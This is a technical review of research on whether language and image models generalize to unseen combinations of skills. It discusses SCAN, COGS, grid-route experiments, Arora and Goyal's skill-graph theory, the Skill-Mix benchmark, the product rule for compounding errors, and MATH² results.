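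Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a network directly to combine words in new ways. The meanings of words change from one small training task to the next, so the network can't memorize them and has to work them out from a few examples, then use the words in new combinations. They report error rates below 1% on the parts of SCAN and COGS that test new words and word combinations rather than new sentence structures. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found a similar benefit on another task, where a network trained this way handled colour-animal pairs that were missing from its examples.

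These scores are now out of date. A model from 2022 already came close to full marks on SCAN and COGS, so a high score from a current model would be weak evidence that it can handle new combinations, especially since its training data may have included the tests.

### When the unseen combination is not unseen

The training set of COGS contains "hedgehog" only as a subject, but a pretrained language model has been trained on plenty of sentences in which someone sees or feeds a hedgehog, so "hedgehog" as an object is not new to it. Its training data may also include the exact test items, since the SCAN commands and their answers have been on a public website for years. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about image generators, arguing that if the training data are hidden, nobody can tell from a score whether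 a model is generalizing or retrieving familiar patterns.

Using a made-up word ensures that nobody has used it in the tested sentence before, but a pretrained model will still have learned the sentence structure. Lake and Baroni added the sentence "I am daxy" and its French translation to the training data of a small translation network. They then tested the network on eight new sentences with "daxy", such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It got all eight right with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

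Similar words can also make a test too easy, even when no test examples have leaked into the training data. If a model represents "run" and "walk" in nearly the same way, a new combination with "run" is hardly new to it once it has seen the same combination with "walk". Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, argue that tests in natural language can therefore give overly optimistic results.

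### When a test mixes length and novelty

The length split of SCAN is meant to test longer outputs, but it also removes combinations from training. "Jump around left" takes 8 actions, so "jump around left thrice" takes 24. Training commands take at most 22 actions, so none of them can contain it. Csordás and colleagues note that 80% of the test commands include compositions that are missing from training for this reason.

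They separated the effect of longer outputs from that of unseen compositions by moving the cutoff. They also replaced the Transformer's usual position numbers, which had made it more likely to stop where training outputs stopped, with the distances between words. Raising the cutoff to 26 actions put the missing compositions back in the training set, and their best model then got every longer command right. At the original cutoff it scored 20%, which is what it would get if it solved every long command with familiar compositions and none of the others. This suggests that the remaining failures came from the unseen compositions rather than the longer outputs.

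CFQ has a milder version of this flaw. In its most demanding splits, the training queries are on average 16–27% shorter than the test queries. Park and colleagues avoided this in their Countdown study by keeping the puzzle size fixed. Two studies from 2026 also vary novelty separately from length or a similar property.

### New maps and longer routes

Tong and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps. The models first trained on random walks on every map, including the test maps. These walks taught them which places are neighbours. The models then trained on shortest routes on only one map. They had to write each route without intermediate reasoning.

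The models found a shortest route more than 90% of the time on new maps that shared no places with the training map. They had seen random walks through these places, but never a shortest route between any of them. A test of unseen combinations needs this design, with familiar parts that the model has not seen used together.

Routes longer than any in training were much harder, even on the training map. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long route into halves of familiar length and tested the halves separately.

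| Length of route | Whole route correct | Both halves correct | Whole route correct when both halves are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 steps | 77% | 85% | 81% |
| 31–40 steps | 53% | 80% | 59% |

As routes got longer, the models became only slightly worse at solving each half. But even when a model could solve both halves, it increasingly failed to produce the whole route. Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised scores, but they still fell as routes got longer. Adding a small number of slightly longer training routes did help. When routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data, success on routes of 30 steps rose to nearly 90%. Shorter routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even in much larger numbers, and routes of 80 steps made the models worse.

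A model can therefore be good at new combinations and bad at longer ones, so a test that mixes the two may mispredict how well it does on each. The models tested were small and answered without reasoning, and models that write out their steps could do better on long routes.

### More combinations or more examples?

Sethi and colleagues studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. They trained the models from scratch on simple drawings, varying size, position, rotation, count, colour and shape. One experiment used four shapes and eight colours, giving 32 combinations. The training data included every shape and every colour, but only some of the pairs.

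When the total number of images was fixed, training on more of the pairs raised accuracy on the held-out pairs, even though the models saw fewer images of each training pair. Adding more images of the same pairs did not consistently raise accuracy. Models trained on 10,000 images covering 75% of the pairs drew every held-out pair correctly.

Most other pairs of properties behaved similarly. When the models combined colour with count, accuracy on the count rose from 38% to 97% as coverage rose from 25% to 75%. The exception was shape with count, where accuracy at 75% coverage was only 10% for shape and 46% for count. In most of these failures, the model drew objects that touched and merged into one. The same models were perfect on the combinations they had trained on, so even high coverage doesn't guarantee success on new ones.

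Values outside the training range were harder, as longer routes were. Models trained on 75% of the combinations of position and rotation got both right for every unseen pair within that range, but they never produced the requested angle when it was outside the range.

In experiments with maps and with shapes and colours, each part had to appear in several combinations before the model could use it freely, and after that more combinations added little. On maps, Tong and colleagues found that including many different places in training mattered more than pairing each place with many destinations. But pairing each place with only one or two destinations did hold the models back, and the benefit of adding more levelled off from about four. In a larger set of experiments with shapes and colours, Sethi and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen pairs was about 40% when each shape appeared with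 two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. How many combinations are enough depends on the task, since even 32 commands with "jump" left Lake and Baroni's network at 88% accuracy.

### What a pass shows about hard problems

In all these tests, the rules for combining parts are few and fixed, and the training data contains many examples of nearly all of them. Keysers and colleagues count 38 rules for all of SCAN. Most of the unseen combinations put a new part into a familiar arrangement. A model that draws its first green triangle has already drawn many other coloured shapes, so it has practised combining colour with shape.

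The example of the greatest common divisor of two polynomials differs from using new words in familiar roles, because no training problem joins the two skills and the solver has to discover how they fit together. The closest case in COGS is "The cake on the table burned", which the original models almost always failed. A high score on new words in familiar roles is therefore weak evidence that a model will solve a hard mathematics problem.

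These tests also make clear which rules to use. "Twice" always means that an action should be repeated, whereas it is rarely obvious which method will solve a hard problem. Stepwise prompting raised accuracy on the SCAN length split from 16% to 99.7%, but on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K only from 60.9% to 62.4%. The researchers found that when a person broke down the GSM8K problems the model had failed, it could solve almost all of them. Current models do far better on GSM8K, but the obstacle for this model was finding the right combination, which SCAN hardly tests.

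To predict success on hard problems, a test should use pairs of skills that the model has not combined in training, not just new numbers or words within a familiar pair. The test problems should be no longer than the training problems and should not name the skills they require. For example, if a model has practised factoring, finding common divisors and solving equations, one could train it on problems that combine two of the three possible pairs and test it on the third.

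## How to measure how many skills a model can combine

A model that can find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials has combined about two skills. Many hard problems require more, and success at combining two skills is weak evidence that a model can combine five. A theory from 2023 relates the number of skills a language model can combine to how well it predicts text. Skill-Mix, a benchmark from the same year, is designed to measure that number directly.

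### A graph of skills and texts

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) represents language as a graph, with pieces of text, from a paragraph to a few pages long, on one side and skills on the other. A line joins each text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. The paper's example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations, so a line joins the sentence to each of these skills.

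Arora and Goyal assume that each text needs k skills, drawn at random from a long list. Nobody has to write the list, so the theory leaves open how big a skill should be.

Arora and Goyal test comprehension with multiple-choice questions such as "Who feared violence?". A model's competence on a skill is the share of texts needing that skill that it gets right. Its competence on a pair of skills is the share it gets right among texts that need both. They define competence the same way for any set of k′ skills, which they call a k′-tuple, as long as k′ is no larger than k.

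An error on a text counts against every skill the text needs. If a text needs five skills and the model fails because it is weak at one, the error still lowers the theory's figure for its competence on all five, and on all ten pairs of them. The model's true competence may therefore be higher than that figure.

### From prediction loss to comprehension errors

Developers measure a language model by its loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the words that came next. Some loss is unavoidable, because a writer could have continued in several ways. The rest, called excess loss, shrinks as models improve. In Winograd's sentence, a human reader is certain that the councilmen feared violence. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators 50% each has an excess loss of log 2, or one bit, on that question.

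The theory's central assumption is that the average loss on comprehension questions tracks the excess loss on ordinary text to within a factor of about 1.1. This is plausible, since a model that mistakes who "they" refers to will also predict the following sentences badly. But Arora and Goyal prove such a link only for rather artificial questions, which ask whether the next word is on one list of words or another.

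A text counts as wrong if the loss on its questions totals at least ½. If the average loss per text is 0.05, at most 10% of texts can be wrong.

### From wrong texts to weak skills

Suppose a model gets 10% of texts wrong. Its average error rate on a skill is then also 10%, but the errors could be concentrated on a few skills. For example, a fifth of the skills could have an error rate of 50% and the rest an error rate of zero. Arora and Goyal's Theorem 8 shows that the errors can't be this concentrated if each text draws its skills at random.

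Let θ be the share of texts that are wrong. The theorem guarantees that at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ, whenever

H(θ) + kθ × [H(αβ) − αβ log(1/α) − (1 − αβ) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0.

Here H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), the logarithms are to base 2, β is greater than 1 and αβ is less than 1.

For θ = 0.1, k = 8 and α = 0.2, which covers 80% of the skills, the smallest β that satisfies the inequality is about 3.07. H(θ) is 0.469, the bracket is −0.588, and kθ is 0.8, so the left side is 0.469 − 0.470, just below zero. At least 80% of the skills therefore have an error rate of at most 3.07 × 0.1, or about 31%.

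The proof is a counting argument. For a fifth of the skills to have error rates above 31%, they would need more than 61% of the lines to texts the model gets wrong, while chance would give them 20%. Such an imbalance is extremely unlikely for any particular tenth of the texts, but the model's errors could fall on any of a great many possible tenths. The first term of the condition measures how many possibilities there are, and the second measures how unlikely the imbalance is for each. When the sum of the terms is negative and the collection of texts is large, almost certainly no tenth of the texts produces the imbalance.

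The guarantee gets stronger when each text needs more skills (k), because a wrong text then spreads its errors over more of them. With 10% of texts wrong, the error limit for 80% of skills falls from 40% at k = 4 to 24% at k = 16. At k = 2, no value of β satisfies the condition for 80% of skills. Arora and Goyal therefore expect training on more complex text to teach skills more efficiently.

### Why the number doubles

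The same theorem also covers sets of skills if we join texts together. Suppose a better model gets only 5% of texts wrong. We join the texts into random pairs and count a joined text as wrong if either half is wrong, so at most 10% of the joined texts are wrong. Each joined text needs 16 skills, which we can group into 8 random pairs. Repeating the earlier calculation with pairs of skills in place of single skills, we find that at least 80% of skill pairs have an error rate of at most 31%.

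Joining four texts at a time gives a result for sets of four skills, and so on. The table shows the limits that the condition gives for k = 8. Each figure is the highest error rate the theory allows on the best 80% of skills, or of sets of skills.

| Skills in the set | 10% of texts wrong | 5% of texts wrong | 2.5% of texts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 9% |
| 2 | 56% | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 98% | 56% | 31% |
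| 8 | no limit | 98% | 56% |

Each time the share of wrong texts halves, the limit that applied to single skills applies to pairs, and the one for pairs applies to sets of four. To relate this to the size of models, Arora and Goyal use a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. The first term is the unavoidable loss, and the other two add up to the excess loss. If N and D both grow tenfold, those two terms fall by factors of about 2.2 and 1.9, so the excess loss roughly halves. The model can therefore combine twice as many skills as well as it combined the original number. Training computation grows roughly with N × D, so each doubling takes about a hundred times as much computation.

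Arora and Goyal illustrate what this implies with a list of 10,000 skills. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills, then after three tenfold scale-ups, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be as good at combining most sets of eight. There are more than 10²⁷ such sets, so its training data could contain only a tiny fraction of them. If the assumptions hold, a model can learn to handle unseen combinations just by getting better at predicting text.

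### Where the guarantee stops

The result depends heavily on the assumption that skills are drawn independently at random, which means any two common skills will often occur together. In real text, skills cluster by subject. Factoring and finding common divisors occur together in algebra books, but a hard research problem may need two techniques from different fields that almost nobody has put in the same paragraph. Arora and Goyal allow for separate subject areas, such as mathematics and news, and apply the theorem within each. But they can't predict how fast loss falls in any one area, so a tenfold scale-up that halves overall excess loss might reduce it much more or much less in mathematics.

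The test texts must also come from the same distribution as the training texts, though an individual text can contain a new combination of skills. Since k′ can't exceed k, the theory covers only combinations of no more skills than an ordinary text requires. If a typical passage takes eight skills to understand, the theory doesn't cover a proof that takes twenty.

A model can satisfy the guarantee and still fail at the combination a user needs. In the worked example, up to a fifth of the skills may have any error rate. A guarantee for a combination the user has chosen requires other assumptions.

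The theory treats a combination as a set of skills, so two solutions that use the same skills in a different order count as the same combination. Arora and Goyal never have to specify what combining skills involves. This keeps the mathematics simple, but the result doesn't explain how a model fits the skills together.

### Sudden gains and plateaus

In Arora and Goyal's account, the number of skills a model can combine grows gradually. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) extends the graph to allow sudden jumps. In this version, a model learns concepts from texts and acquires skills from concepts. Skills come in levels, and an advanced skill requires certain skills from the level below and at least one concept of its own.

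Two skills on the same level become linked when the training data brings them together often enough, through enough different pairs of concepts, and the model has the prerequisites for both. Nayak and Varshney assume that if the data links skill A with B and B with C, the model can also combine A with C. Under this assumption, the model can do a task if a chain of links connects every pair of skills the task needs.

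With random links, chains behave in a surprising way. Let c be the average number of links per skill. While c is below 1, the skills form many small groups, and most pairs have no chain between them. Above 1, one large group appears. Its share γ of all the skills satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ).

The large group contains a share γ of the skills, which is 58% when c is 1.5, 80% when c is 2 and 94% when c is 3. A task that needs m skills succeeds with a probability of at least γ^m. For a task with five skills, this minimum is 7%, 32% and 74% respectively, so doubling the links from c = 1.5 to c = 3 raises it more than tenfold.

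If a task needs skills from several distinct levels, a model's accuracy rises when one level becomes connected, stalls, and rises again when the next level does. A plateau would then be poor evidence that the model has reached its limit.

The assumption about chains is the weak point, because it means that a model trained on two of the three possible pairs of skills will manage the third. Tests of unseen combinations are meant to check whether that is true. If a model fails such a test, Nayak and Varshney's predictions don't apply to it.

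### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *SKILL-MIX*, turned the idea into a test of whether models can use several skills in one short text. Arora and Goyal are among them. They chose 101 language skills that have an entry or listing in Wikipedia, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (reasoning from "if P then Q" and P to Q). They also chose 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and duelling. The test then works as follows:

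1. A program draws k skills and one topic at random.
2. The model receives the names of the skills, with a definition and an example of each, and writes a short text on the topic that illustrates them all.
3. The model gets a chance to improve its answer, which must have at most k − 1 sentences.
4. A second model grades the answer. It gives one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length, so the maximum is k + 3.

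For each draw, the model writes three texts. The grader marks each text three times, and the majority of the three markings decides each point. The main score is the share of draws for which at least one of the three texts gets full marks.

In one draw with k = 4, the topic was duelling and the skills were self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is usually true) and everyday physics. GPT-4's duellist called victory in "this dance with steel" "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", which covers the metaphor and the physics. The duellist then claimed to be nimble, as most duellists of such renown are (the syllogism), and blamed any defeat on uneven ground (the self-serving bias). The answer was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 shortened it when asked to check its work. Yu and colleagues tried six questions with k = 4 themselves and took an average of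 more than seven minutes on each.

The table gives their main results, with GPT-4 as the grader. Each score comes from 100 draws, except Falcon's scores, which come from 30. They tested every model up to k = 4 and skipped higher k for models whose score had already fallen below 5%.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
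| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| Xwin-LM 70B | 42% | 22% | 9% | 8% | – |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| Falcon 180B | 27% | 0% | 3% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The number of skills a model can combine depends on the score required. GPT-4 could combine two skills at a required score of 90%, four at 50% and six at 25%. These scores also count the best of three attempts, so someone who will use a model's first answer should score only first attempts. If the attempts on each draw are independent, GPT-4's 36% at k = 5 means that a single attempt succeeded between 14% and 36% of the time.

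Full marks is also a strict measure at high k, because an answer that misses one skill counts as a failure. At k = 6, GPT-4 got full marks on 29% of draws, but it illustrated an average of 84% of the skills, or about five out of six. That is nearly a success for a text meant to illustrate several skills, but a proof with one missing step usually fails, so full marks is the better guide for hard problems.

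Other benchmarks ranked these models differently. Xwin-LM had just overtaken GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a popular test of general writing, but on Skill-Mix it was about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Falcon 180B ranked above LLaMA-2 70B on a well-known leaderboard but did no better on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspect that some developers trained their models to do well on the leaderboards at the expense of general ability.

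The three LLaMA-2 models come closest to testing the theory, because they share their training data and the largest is ten times the size of the smallest. At k = 2, the smallest scored 5% and the largest 28%. If making a model ten times larger doubled the number of skills it could combine, the largest should do as well at k = 4 as the smallest did at k = 2, but it scored 0%. This isn't a fair test, though, because the theory requires the training data to grow as well, and 100 draws are too few to distinguish rates this low. Skill-Mix also tests how well models write texts, while the theory is about how well they understand them.

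### Had GPT-4 seen these combinations before?

Yu and colleagues estimated how many of GPT-4's successes must have been new. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the researchers used RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, in its place. They removed 17 skills that occur in at least 5% of passages, which left 84. They sampled thousands of three-sentence passages and had GPT-4 judge whether each contained a particular skill or topic. The average skill occurred in at most 1.44% of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%. The collection has at most 50 billion sentences, so it contains at most about 50 billion three-sentence passages.

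If skills and topics occur independently, the average number of passages that contain a given set of five skills and a given topic is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.068.

There are 30,872,016 ways to choose five of the 84 skills, which makes about 3.1 billion combinations with 100 topics. The collection has an average of 0.068 passages per combination, so it can cover at most 210 million combinations. On the strictest version of the test, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of draws at k = 5, which suggests that it could write texts for about 370 million combinations. At least 160 million of those, or 43%, are therefore missing from the collection. Yu and colleagues give a more cautious estimate of more than a third. At k = 6, the collection averages 0.001 passages per combination and GPT-4 scored 8%, so nearly all of its successes would be new.

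The estimate for k = 5 is fragile. Only about 39 of 100 random draws of five skills would avoid the 17 common ones, so the 12% probably reflects about five successful draws. If GPT-4's training data was ten times larger than RedPajama and otherwise similar, the limit rises to 0.68 and the argument fails. Answers at k = 5 can also have four sentences, which leaves more room for each skill. Yu and colleagues checked that skills occur independently, but only for pairs. The k = 6 estimate is much safer on most of these points, because even if combinations were 50 times as common in the training data as in RedPajama, more than a third of the successes would still be new.

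A larger difficulty is that each combination in this calculation includes a topic. Leaving out the topic gives

0.0144⁵ × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 31.

RedPajama could therefore contain a typical set of five skills about 31 times, across all topics. GPT-4 might have seen a metaphor, a red herring and the other three skills together in a text about politics, and then used them in one about beekeeping. That would be an achievement, but the combination of skills would not be new. At k = 6, the expected number of occurrences is about 0.45 per set, so the sets on which GPT-4 succeeded could still be among those it had seen. The estimate is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't copying texts, but much weaker evidence that it was combining skills that had never occurred together.

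### What can distort the score

The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of model. At k = 2, LLaMA-2 70B got full marks on 90% of draws when it graded its own answers, but on only 28% when GPT-4 graded them. At k = 3, the figures were 47% and 2%. LLaMA-2 70B graded every model generously, especially smaller models in its own family, and Yu and colleagues saw a weaker bias of the same kind among GPT models. Graders also misapplied the definitions of skills. In one case, the skill was "complex question", which means a question with a hidden assumption, but LLaMA-2 gave a point for a question that was complex in the everyday sense.

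People may be no better at grading than models. When five researchers in language processing graded five of GPT-4's answers, their marks for a given point had an average standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's marks differed from their average by about the same amount. The researchers were also less willing than the grader models to agree that an answer made sense, a point the models awarded more than 90% of the time. A fair check is to repeat the grading with a model from another developer. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) did this with Claude 3 Opus in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, after fine-tuning small models on texts that GPT-4 had written and graded.

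Grading errors also have a larger effect as k grows, because full marks require more points. If a grader wrongly withholds each point 5% of the time, a perfect answer would get full marks 77% of the time at k = 2 and 66% at k = 5. Part of any decline in scores as k grows may therefore come from grading errors.

Some skills are so common in ordinary writing that a model can illustrate them almost by accident. A model can also appear to use a skill by naming it, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote of two duellists that "a self serving bias consumed their thoughts". Yu and colleagues rescored the answers, first giving no points for skills named in the text, and then also excluding combinations that included any of the 17 common skills.

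| Model and scoring | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, no points for named skills | 91% | 63% | 45% | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-4, also no common skills | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no points for named skills | 43% | 10% | 1% | 0% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, also no common skills | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | – |

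GPT-4's score at k = 5 falls from 36% to 12%, while its score at k = 2 hardly changes. Yu and colleagues recommend the strictest version.

Overlap between skills also inflates k. One of the 101 skills is the fallacy of accident, which ignores an exception to a general rule, as in arguing that surgeons are criminals because they cut people with knives. Yu and colleagues use a definition in which this fallacy occurs within a statistical syllogism, which is also on the list. A text that illustrates the first skill already contains most of what the second requires, so a draw with both is easier than a typical draw with the same k. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) keeps only the rhetorical and literary skills, because the other categories overlap more.

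A low score can also reflect weakness in individual skills. Yu and colleagues started at k = 2, but Zhao and colleagues also tested k = 1, where LLaMA-2 13B got full marks only 46% of the time before any extra training. Its failures at k = 2 are therefore poor evidence that it can't combine skills. The test should include k = 1 to check for this.

Skill-Mix's most serious limitation for predicting success on hard problems is that it does not test skill selection, because the prompt names and explains every skill. Park and colleagues found that a model rarely recognised which Countdown puzzles needed a given form of solution. A model with this weakness could still do very well on Skill-Mix.

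The skills in a Skill-Mix answer also depend on each other less than the steps of a calculation do. A wrong remainder in Euclid's algorithm makes every later step wrong, but a clumsy metaphor in the first sentence of an answer doesn't spoil a red herring in the second. The sentence limit does force some skills to share a sentence, which takes ingenuity, so Skill-Mix is closer to a test of how many constraints a model can satisfy at once.

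### Scores for current models

No Skill-Mix scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026 appear to be public. Recent studies have used the test on small models at low k. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), for example, tests a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 50 requests at k = 2, with GPT-5 as the grader. The 2023 results are several model generations old, so GPT-4's 29% at k = 6 is probably far below what the best models can now do.

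Running the original *SKILL-MIX* test on a current model would be easy but not very informative. The public code includes only about a tenth of the skills and topics, to make it harder for developers to train for the test. Ten skills and ten topics allow 2,520 draws at k = 5. Those skills have been public since 2023, along with sample answers, so a current model may have trained on them. The full lists are secret, and developers can get a score on them only by submitting a model to the benchmark's leaderboard.

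A newer measure, from *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* by a team that includes Arora, is closer to what a hard problem requires. According to arxiviq, it estimates how hard it is for a model to switch from one reasoning skill to another within a chain of reasoning. The measure depends on direction, so it can rate a switch from algebra to geometry as harder than the reverse.

For a specific model and task, it is probably best to write a new list of skills from the task's subject and raise k, the number of skills each question combines, until the score falls. Half of the questions could name the skills they require and the other half could leave them unnamed, all with checkable answers. The gap between the two scores would then show how much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right skills.

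## How to predict success on a combination from success on its parts

A list of 100 skills contains 161,700 sets of three, so nobody can test a model on every combination it might need. Testing each skill once and calculating the success rates on combinations would take far less work. The simplest method is the product rule, which multiplies the success rates on the individual skills to predict the success rate on their combination.

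Suppose a model factors polynomials correctly 90% of the time and picks out the factors that two lists share 95% of the time. To find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, it has to factor both and then pick out the factors they share. The rule multiplies the success rates, counting each skill once per use, so it predicts 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%.

### Where the rule comes from

If a solution needs k steps and every step must be right, its chance of success is

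P(all right) = P(1st right) × P(2nd right, given the 1st) × … × P(kth right, given all the earlier ones).

This is always true. The product rule replaces each factor with the success rate that the skill has on its own:

P(all right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

Multiplying the success rates of the individual skills works if the steps are independent, meaning that getting one step right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right. Each skill must also work as well inside the longer problem as it does alone. If all k steps have the same success rate p, the predicted success rate for the combination is pᵏ.

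| Skills needed (k) | 90% reliable at each | 99% reliable at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

If a model is 90% reliable on each skill, its predicted success rate drops below half when it combines seven skills, compared with 69 skills if it is 99% reliable. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a model combine about ten times as many skills with the same predicted success.

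Predictions for large k are also sensitive to measurement errors. With 20 skills, the rule predicts 82% success if each skill is 99% reliable and 67% if each is 98% reliable. Testing each skill on 100 problems is too few to distinguish those two rates.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues popularized the argument that language models' errors compound. They represented tasks such as long multiplication as graphs of small steps, and argued that if a model rarely recovers from a mistake, its chance of a wrong answer approaches certainty exponentially as the graph grows. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. If we count each multiplication as 20 steps, a success rate of 97.4% per step would produce that result. The argument holds for a model that never corrects itself, but many current models check their work.

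### What the rule leaves out

The product rule's predictions are too low when some problems are easier than others at every step, because success at one step then often goes with success at the next. Suppose half of all problems are clearly worded, and a model gets every step of those right but gets each step of the others right only half the time. Its average on each skill is 75%, so the product rule predicts that it will solve 56% of two-step problems. It actually solves 100% of the clearly worded ones and 25% of the others, or 62.5% overall.

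Most of the direct evidence shows models doing worse than the rule predicts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures how often a model gets a two-step question wrong despite getting each step right separately. For example, a model may correctly name the country a park is in, and that country's capital, but give the wrong answer when asked for the capital of the country where the park is. This measure, called the compositionality gap, comes from a 2022 study of GPT-3, and the 2025 paper confirms the gap in newer models, including versions of Llama 3. If the steps were independent, there would be almost no gap, because the model has already got both steps right on the same example.

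*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports a similar result for separate tasks in one prompt. The researchers kept only tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts, but accuracy still dropped when they put several together, except on two datasets that need little reasoning. The prompts were rarely too long for the models, so that doesn't explain the drop. Part of the drop would occur under the product rule, though, because a task that a model solves only 90% of the time still has a 73% chance of passing the three-attempt filter.

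*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports an extreme case where the rule fails. The researchers trained skills separately and inserted irrelevant text into half of the training prompts so that the skills would still work when interrupted. Each skill worked 100% of the time alone, so the rule predicts 100% success for pairs, but the median pair succeeded 0.3% of the time.

A result in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) helps explain how this can happen. In a chain of steps, the model carries out the later steps with the task and all its earlier results in its context. A test of a single skill may never put the model in that situation, so a low error rate on the test doesn't limit how high its error rate can be in the chain.

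The rule also assumes that the model knows which skills to use. If it finds the right combination with probability s, a better prediction is

P(success) = s × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

If a model is 90% reliable at each of two skills but recognises only half the time that a problem needs them, it will succeed on about 40% of such problems. The plain rule of multiplying the two success rates predicts 81%.

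### Checking and correcting

A model that finds and fixes its mistakes can do much better than the rule predicts. If it corrects a share c of its errors at each step, the success rate per step rises from p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − c).

If p is 90% and c is 80%, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a ten-step problem is solved 82% of the time instead of 35%.

If the model also checks its work when someone tests a skill alone, the measured success rate already includes these corrections, and the product rule can still hold. The rule fails when the whole problem allows checks that its parts don't. Finding the roots of a polynomial may take ten error-prone steps, but substituting the answers into the polynomial checks the result of all ten at once. If a model has a 35% chance of success per attempt and can check the final answer perfectly, five independent attempts give it an 88% chance of success.

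Some checks are weaker. If a model proposes x² + 1 as the GCD of two polynomials, dividing both by it can show that it is a common divisor but not that it is the greatest. A proof in ordinary language may have no simple check. So before using the product rule, it helps to ask how the model could find out that its answer is wrong.

### MATH² and the square of the score

The best-known evidence for the product rule is MATH², a set of 210 questions from *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*. Each question combines two skills from the competition problems in MATH. To make the set, a program drew random pairs of skills and gave a language model three sample problems for each skill. If the model judged the skills too similar, the program discarded the pair. Otherwise, the model wrote a question that needed both. It then tried to solve the question while looking for flaws, checked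 it against seven criteria and solved it four more times. The program discarded the question if those four answers were all different.

Graduate students in computer science reviewed 813 of the surviving questions, improved some and kept 210. All 25 models did worse on MATH² than on MATH, and most scored close to the square of their MATH score. The last column of the table gives the exponent that turns each model's MATH score into its MATH² score, which would be 2 for an exact square.

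| Model | MATH | Square of MATH score | MATH² | Difference, in points | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Omni | 77.54% | 60.1% | 60.29% | +0.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.89% | 48.8% | 42.38% | −6.5 | 2.4 |
| MetaMath-13B | 17.98% | 3.2% | 0.48% | −2.8 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.73% | 52.9% | 63.41% | +10.5 | 1.4 |

Across all 25 models, the square is off by an average of 2.0 points, and it is within 3 points for 21 of them. With only 210 questions, chance alone often moves a score near 50% by 3 or 4 points, so it could explain part of the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

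The other two misses in the table are harder to dismiss. MetaMath-13B got about one question right, where the square predicts seven. Its developers trained it on artificial questions derived from MATH and GSM8K, and the paper suggests that it fitted those benchmarks too closely. If so, its MATH score overstates its skills.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for getting tasks right. The paper suggests that such training helps models generalize. Checking and correcting would also produce a score above the square. But the 7B and 14B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, trained on the same kind of reasoning, score within a point of the square, so neither explanation is complete.

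### Do the questions really need two skills?

The paper's explanation is a version of the product rule. A model's MATH score is roughly its average success rate on a skill. If a MATH² question needs two skills chosen at random, and success on them is independent, the model's average MATH² score should be about the square of its MATH score. The paper infers from the good fit that the questions require two distinct skills.

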